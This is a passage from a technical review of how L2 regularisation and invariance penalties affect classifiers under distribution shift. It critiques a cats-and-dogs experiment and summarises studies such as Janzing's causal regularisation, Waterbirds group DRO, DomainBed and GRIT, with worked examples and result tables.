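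If there is an overlap, the test dogs were not used to train the logistic regression, but they were used to train the network that supplied its features. A network can produce systematically different features for images from its own training set, as noted for He and colleagues' non-i.i.d. index. The Kaggle cats were probably not in that training set, so the features could help to separate dogs from cats simply because the network had been trained on only one of the groups.

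Even without an overlap, all the dog photographs come from one collection and all the cat photographs from another. The makers of Stanford Dogs kept only images of at least 200 × 200 pixels and removed blurred or distorted pictures and extreme close-ups by hand. Casteels and Hellinckx mention no such selection for the cats. Many of the dog photographs also include people. A classifier could use image quality, framing or other traces of the source to predict the species.

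Such a correlation would be spurious, but it could be present in all the training clusters and in the test set. If so, a penalty on weights that vary between clusters wouldn't target it, and using it would raise the test AUC of both classifiers. The experiment therefore can't show that the penalty favours causal correlations, even if the whole gain of 0.032 comes from the penalty. A test on cats and dogs from a third source, with the same selection rules for both species, would be more informative.

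## L2 and invariance penalties in other tests

L2 shrinks weights whether or not the correlations they rely on are stable, so its effect on shifted data depends on where the spurious feature lies. It has reduced networks' reliance on spurious patterns that appear in only a few training images, but has also lowered accuracy on rare groups. Invariance penalties have done best when researchers knew in advance which correlation would change. Ordinary training has matched them on standard image benchmarks, where mainly the appearance of the inputs changes.

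### Which directions L2 shrinks

The effect is easiest to calculate for linear regression, where L2 regularisation has the name ridge regression. If the features are uncorrelated, minimising E[(Y − w·X)²] + λ‖w‖² gives

wⱼ = bⱼ · vⱼ / (vⱼ + λ)

where bⱼ is the weight without a penalty and vⱼ is the variance of feature j. L2 therefore removes a larger share of the weight of a feature that varies little. If the features are correlated, the same formula holds for their principal components. In logistic regression, the curvature of the loss takes roughly the place of the variance.

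Suppose in the training data Y = 0.5X₁ + 2X₂ + noise, where X₁ has variance 4, X₂ has variance 0.25 and the noise has variance 1. Each feature accounts for the same amount of variation in Y. One feature is a cause of Y, and the other is a spurious feature whose relation to Y changes sign in the test data. The table shows the correlation between the prediction and Y for this invented example.

| λ | Weights of X₁ and X₂ | Training data | Test data if X₂ is spurious | Test data if X₁ is spurious |
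|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 2 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| 10 | 0.14, 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.53 | −0.53 |

L2 helps if the spurious feature has the low variance, but gives predictions the wrong sign if the cause does. The training data are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which applies. Given two environments in which only the spurious weight differed, a variation-weighted penalty would shrink the spurious feature's weight in either case.

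Cross-validation on random parts of a large training set would choose a λ near zero, because the fit to training-like data only gets worse as λ grows. It would therefore miss the benefit in the favourable case. The effect of L2 also depends on how the features are scaled. If the user first rescales both features to variance 1, L2 shrinks their weights by the same factor, and the correlation in the test data stays at 0 for every λ. The same is true of principal components, so L2 can act quite differently on the same photographs depending on whether the user rescales the components.

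### Hidden common causes as a kind of overfitting

In one setting, spurious effects do tend to gather in low-variance directions. Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, compares two problems that distort estimates of the causal weights a in the linear model Y = a·X + E. In the first, the sample is small, and the features X correlate with the noise E by chance. In the second, the data are unlimited, but hidden variables influence both X and E. Janzing supposes that a random matrix mixes many independent hidden sources into X, and a random vector mixes them into E. If there are as many sources as the small sample has examples, and the distributions match, the covariances used in regression have the same joint distribution in both problems. Ridge regression and the lasso then reduce confounding just as they reduce overfitting, even with infinite data.

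The error in the weights is largest in directions where the features vary least. In a direction with standard deviation s, the typical error is proportional to 1/s, so it is four times as large for s = 0.5 as for s = 2. By assumption, the causal weights are on average equally large in all directions. Shrinking the weights in low-variance directions therefore removes more error than signal.

Ordinary cross-validation cannot find the right λ for this purpose because it selects the λ that predicts best under the confounded distribution. Janzing notes that cross-validation would need data from different distributions, which leaving out whole clusters is meant to imitate. His method, ConCorr, estimates the strength of the confounding from how strongly the fitted weights concentrate in low-variance directions, then chooses λ so that the weight vector has the length expected of the causal weights.

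In simulations with 30 features, 1,000 examples and hidden common causes, he counted a run as a success if the estimate was clearly closer to the causal weights than both the unpenalised fit and a vector of zeros were. Ridge regression succeeded in 69% of runs with ConCorr and 8% with cross-validation, and the lasso succeeded in 55% and 15%. With 50 examples and no hidden causes, ridge regression succeeded about equally often with either method (63% and 65%).

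Real data with known causal weights are rare. Janzing used a dataset that relates the taste of red wine to 11 ingredients, treated the full regression as causal, and then hid the alcohol content to create confounding. On a scale where 0 is exact, the relative error fell from about 0.8 to 0.45 with ridge regression and 0.35 with the lasso. However, setting every weight to zero gives an error of 0.5, which is only slightly worse than ridge regression.

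Janzing asks readers not to quote the result without its strong assumptions, which matter for photographs. He assumes many hidden sources whose effects combine almost like noise. He also proves a more general bound for nonlinear models, in which the extra error from interpreting a regression causally is proportional to √((d + 1)/ℓ), where ℓ is the number of sources and d measures how varied the candidate models are. With one dominant source, such as whether the photographer was indoors, the bound guarantees little. The background may also account for much of the variance in the features, which is the unfavourable case in the ridge example.

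### Spurious patterns in a few training images

L2 also discourages reliance on correlations that only a few examples support. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a small pattern, such as a square in one corner, to a few training images of one class. They did this with three training sets, two of 60,000 images and one of 50,000. After training, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often it raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 10 percentage points.

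When the pattern was strong random noise, this share rose significantly with only three altered training images, on all three datasets and for both classes tested. Accuracy on unaltered test images hardly changed, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem. Accuracy on test images with the pattern began to fall further at around 10 to 100 altered training images.

The effect also occurred with natural backgrounds. Yang and colleagues removed one context, such as autumn scenes, from the training images of NICO++ and then added back ten images from that context, all of the same class. In five of nine trials, the network assigned significantly more test images from that context to that class.

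Weight decay (the usual form of L2 for neural networks) of a suitable strength made the networks less sensitive to the pattern and raised accuracy on images that contained it, with little loss of accuracy on normal images. Adding random noise to the inputs did the same. Neither method completely prevented the networks from learning the correlation. Limiting the size of the gradients did not help without lowering accuracy. These results are relevant to the comparison with invariance penalties because none of the methods required anyone to identify the pattern or divide the data into groups.

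Yang and colleagues also analyse a linear model with an invariant feature and a spurious pattern. In their solution, the weight of the pattern relative to the invariant feature is proportional to

(σ_inv² + λ) / (σ_sp² + λ + ½γ(1 − γ)‖x_sp‖²)

Here σ_inv² and σ_sp² are the noise variances of the two features, γ is the share of the class that carries the pattern, and ‖x_sp‖ is the pattern's size. They conclude that L2 suppresses features found in few examples, but under their formula the ratio falls as λ grows only if σ_inv² is larger than the other terms in the denominator that do not contain λ, a further condition they do not state.

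In one of their illustrations, ‖x_sp‖² is 5, σ_inv² is 0.5 and σ_sp² is 0.1. If 1% of the class carries the pattern, raising λ from 0 to 1 divides the pattern's relative weight by three. With the two noise variances swapped, the same increase in λ multiplies that weight by 3.8. As in the ridge example, L2 favours the feature with more variance, whether or not that feature is spurious.

### Strong L2 and the worst group

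In the Waterbirds training set, bird type is spuriously correlated with background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a water bird on land. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues studied how L2 affects such rare groups in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They trained networks both in the ordinary way and with group DRO, which minimises the highest group loss.

With standard settings, both kinds of network fitted almost every training image, including those in the rarest group. All the group losses are then close to zero, so group DRO has little to correct. Penalties on differences in losses or gradients should also have little effect, since those differences vanish too. A penalty on the weights themselves, such as the non-i.i.d. penalty, would still have an effect.

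Sagawa and colleagues therefore raised the L2 coefficient from its default of 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, where blond men are the rarest group. They tested early stopping separately. The third dataset, MultiNLI, contains sentence pairs in which words such as "never" correlate with the label "contradiction". The table gives accuracy on the worst test group, in per cent.

| Dataset | Training | Standard L2 | Strong L2 | Early stopping |
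|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ordinary | 60.0 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| | group DRO | 76.9 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | ordinary | 41.1 | 37.8 | 25.0 |
| | group DRO | 41.1 | 86.7 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | ordinary | 65.7 | not reported | 66.0 |
| | group DRO | 66.4 | not reported | 77.7 |

Strong L2 more than doubled worst-group accuracy on CelebA when training prioritised the worst group. With ordinary training, it lowered worst-group accuracy on both image datasets. For the language network on MultiNLI, stronger L2 gave similar or lower worst-group accuracy.

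This fits the results on rare patterns. L2 stops a network from learning what only a few examples support. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, those few examples contained the spurious pattern. In Waterbirds, they are the birds on unusual backgrounds, which show that the background is unreliable. With strong L2, ordinary training no longer fitted these birds, and worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% even on the training data.

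On CelebA, strong L2 raised the average test accuracy of ordinary training from 94.8% to 95.8% but lowered accuracy for the worst group. Someone who chose λ by cross-validation on random parts of the data would have preferred the strong penalty, because average accuracy does not show the drop in the worst group.

### Causally regularised logistic regression

The closest published relative of the cats-and-dogs experiment compares several logistic regressions on photographs with shifted backgrounds. Shen, Cui and colleagues (2018), in *Causally Regularized Learning with Agnostic Data Selection Bias*, do not divide the training data into groups. Their method, CRLR, gives each example a weight and alternates between two steps:

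1. Fit a logistic regression to the weighted examples, with both L1 (the lasso penalty) and L2 on its weights.
2. Adjust the example weights so that, for every feature, the examples with it and those without it have similar averages of all the other features.

Suppose that 50 of 100 photographs show a dog's nose and are labelled "dog". Of these, 40 have grass in the background, compared with ten of the other 50. Grass therefore predicts the label correctly 80% of the time. Counting each photograph in the two large combinations (nose with grass, neither nose nor grass) a quarter as much gives all four combinations equal total weight. After this reweighting, grass predicts the label correctly only 50% of the time, while the nose still predicts it perfectly. The method requires every combination to occur in the data and assumes that the features include everything that could confound the result.

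Shen and colleagues tested CRLR on ten categories of photographs, each with five contexts, such as dogs on grass or in snow. They trained on three contexts, with 66% of the training images from one of them, chose the settings on the fourth and tested on the fifth. All the methods could therefore benefit from validation on shifted data, which L2 did not have in Casteels and Hellinckx's experiment. In a second test, they trained on one of four collections of object images and tested on another. The table gives accuracy averaged over categories for the first test, calculated here from the paper's results, and over pairs of collections for the second.

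| Method | New contexts | New collections |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.656 | 0.810 |
| Logistic regression with L1 | 0.637 | 0.888 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.653 | 0.869 |
| CRLR | 0.697 | 0.895 |

CRLR had the highest accuracy in nine of the ten categories. Its largest gain was for dogs, where it reached 0.727, compared with 0.565 for plain logistic regression. L1 alone achieved most of the improvement over plain logistic regression (0.078 of 0.085) when the images came from new collections, but not when a background that had been common in training disappeared.

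Shen and colleagues attribute the improvement over logistic regression to balancing the features. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of balancing, because CRLR also includes L1 and L2 penalties and none of the baselines is a logistic regression with L2 or with both. The nearest substitute is the linear support vector machine, which has an L2 penalty in its standard form. They also used hand-designed image features and avoided pretrained networks, which had already been trained on images of objects in almost every context. The gain might be smaller with features like those from ResNet-50.

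### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had developed many methods that they said generalised to new environments, but they had used different networks, datasets and tuning rules. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test suite, DomainBed, with nine algorithms and seven image datasets. The algorithms included ordinary training on the pooled data, invariant risk minimisation, group DRO and several methods that make feature distributions similar across environments. None penalised differences between classifier weights.

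For every dataset, they left out each environment in turn as the test set. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and repeated the whole study three times, which required 45,900 networks. Each algorithm's settings came from three selection methods:

- **Training-environment validation** keeps the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments.
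- **Leave-one-environment-out validation** trains without each training environment in turn and keeps the settings with the highest average accuracy on the omitted ones.
- **Test-environment validation** uses examples from the test environment, limited to one look per combination of settings. The researchers do not consider this a valid benchmark, because a user would not have such data.

Casteels and Hellinckx used a version of the first method for λ and a version of the second for α. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that inconsistent tuning can produce differences in results that look like differences between algorithms. They argue that an algorithm is incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its settings.

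"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" concluded that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best methods on all seven datasets. On four of them, its average accuracy was higher than the best earlier results the researchers found.

| Dataset | Best earlier result | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST (digits at six angles) | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 84.5 | 85.7 |
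| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Office-Home (office and household objects) | 65.5 | 67.5 |

These gaps reflect more than the training objective. Most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used ResNet-18, a smaller network than the ResNet-50 that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used. They also had more training images than usual for the rotated digits. Comparisons within DomainBed are fairer because all the algorithms used the same networks, image augmentation and number of trials.

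### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shift

The main objection to using DomainBed against invariance penalties concerns its datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves note that in six of the seven, the environment changes the distribution of images but probably does not affect how images relate to labels. For example, a sketch and a photograph of a dog are both labelled "dog". Only the coloured digits have a spurious feature whose relation to the label changes by design.

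If P(y | x) is the same in all environments, a sufficiently flexible classifier fitted to the pooled data is already invariant where it has enough examples, so an invariance penalty has nothing to correct. A classifier trained in the ordinary way can still rely on the background in such data, as Beery and colleagues showed with wildlife camera images, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included in DomainBed. But changes in image style may mainly test whether the network has learned general features. DomainBed is therefore good evidence about shifts in appearance but weaker evidence about reversed correlations.

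Method rankings also differ across datasets with known spurious correlations. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) used results from an earlier benchmark study to compare the same methods on several of these datasets. Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA and negatively correlated with those on NICO++, so methods that did well on Waterbirds tended to do badly on NICO++. A ranking by average accuracy therefore depends on which datasets researchers include.

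Label errors can change the outcome as well. Classifiers with higher accuracy on training-like data usually also have higher accuracy on shifted data, and when this holds, ordinary tuning is a reasonable guide. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that it did not hold on coloured digits and satellite images when some training labels were wrong. On the satellite images, it held when there were no label errors, and also when there were errors but training stopped before the network had fitted them. Regularisation can therefore affect accuracy on shifted data simply by preventing a network from memorising errors.

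### Pretrained features in 2025 and 2026

Recent work often keeps a network's features fixed and changes only the last layer, as Casteels and Hellinckx did. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) describes the second stage of this approach as logistic regression on the features from ordinary training. The approach works only if those features already include the ones that define the class and the problem is how the last layer weights them. The ProME experiments on Waterbirds are consistent with this, since an invariance penalty during training lost nearly all its advantage once the last layer was refitted on group-labelled data.

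For such a classifier, the direction of the weight vector determines the errors on each group. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed features with an extreme spurious correlation, the worst group's error depends on how well the weights align with the real difference between the classes and how strongly they align with the spurious one. The paper uses this result to justify a penalty on the network's features. L2 doesn't distinguish between the real and spurious differences, and changes the alignment only through the features' variances.

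Weight decay can nevertheless matter more than the method under test. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) studies methods that penalise a network for using image regions that people have marked as irrelevant, varying both the weight decay and the share of training images with such marks. On one complex dataset, the accuracy of four methods depended strongly on weight decay but did not change with the share of marked images. Another method needed at least some marks and was insensitive to weight decay. Researchers who compare methods with weight decay left at its default could therefore credit or blame the wrong component.

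The most direct recent test of invariance with fixed pretrained features uses pairs of inputs instead of groups. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2026), in *GRIT*, start from pairs that should have the same label and differ only in something irrelevant, such as one bird on two backgrounds. The method has four steps:

1. Subtract the features of one member of each pair from those of the other.
2. Find the r directions in which these differences vary most.
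3. Remove those directions from the features of all training examples.
4. Fit a classifier to what remains, choosing r with validation data.

They compare this with a penalty on the squared difference in score between the members of each pair:

λ Σ_a v_a (u_a·w)²

where u_a is a direction and v_a is the average squared difference along it. This is L2 with a separate strength for each direction. If errors in the pairs add the same variance σ² in every direction, the penalty gains the term λσ²‖w‖² on average, which is ordinary L2. Noisy pairs therefore make the penalty shrink useful features as well. Removing directions avoids this as long as the irrelevant variation is stronger than the errors.

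Bai and colleagues combined each approach with eight training objectives, including ordinary training and group DRO, on versions of the coloured digits and Waterbirds that include pairs. Removing directions raised average accuracy on shifted data for every objective on both datasets, and beat the penalty in 15 of 16 comparisons. This is good evidence that information about what should not matter can help even with pretrained features, but someone has to supply the pairs. The simplest form of their error bound also needs more pairs than features, which would mean more than 2,048 pairs for ResNet-50.

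Changing the training data is another alternative to a penalty. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the proportions of four groups, formed by two classes and two backgrounds, affect a classifier with normally distributed features. The test data contain all four groups in equal proportions. Training on equal proportions gave an accuracy of 0.921. Of the nearly 118,000 other mixtures examined, a tenth reached at least 0.918, including some far from balanced.

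Average accuracy again shows only part of the loss. By their formula, a classifier that gives the background a tenth of the relative weight of the causal feature has an average accuracy of 0.918, only 0.003 below the best. Its accuracy on animals with the unusual background is 0.897, a loss of 0.024. Pan and colleagues' analysis does not by itself show how L2 compares. There still seems to be no benchmark that tunes L2 and a penalty on cluster weights in the same way, on the same modern features.

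### Results by type of shift

The results are easier to reconcile when they are grouped by what changes between training and test data.

| What changes | Examples | What has worked |
|---|---|---|
| A known spurious correlation weakens or reverses, and groups or pairs expose it | coloured digits, VQA-CP, the paired data of Bai and colleagues | invariance penalties, or removing the unstable directions |
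| Rare groups with known labels become common | Waterbirds, CelebA | group DRO with strong L2, or refitting the last layer |
| The inputs look different but the labels mean the same | most of DomainBed, the object collections of Shen and colleagues | ordinary training or a standard penalty, at about the level of special methods |
| A pattern from a few training images becomes common | the altered images of Yang and colleagues | L2, although it does not remove the effect |
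| A correlation that held in every training group fails | a background equally reliable in all groups | neither approach dependably |

Invariance penalties have their clearest advantage in the first row, where the groups follow the source of the shift. On VQA-CP, grouping by question type raised accuracy, while random groups made almost no difference. Some of the best results on the coloured digits depended on settings chosen with test data.

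L2 is more practical for rare patterns, because people can't form groups around a pattern they haven't noticed. For rare groups, L2 helps only when combined with a loss that protects them. Many real shifts belong to several rows at once. For example, photographs from a new website may differ in style, the mix of breeds, and the link between background and species.

In the last row, an invariance penalty has no variation to act on. L2 may still shrink the weight on the spurious feature if that feature has low variance, but will favour it if the variance is high. Image quality may be such a feature in the cats-and-dogs data. Pairs of images showing the same animal at different qualities could expose the correlation.
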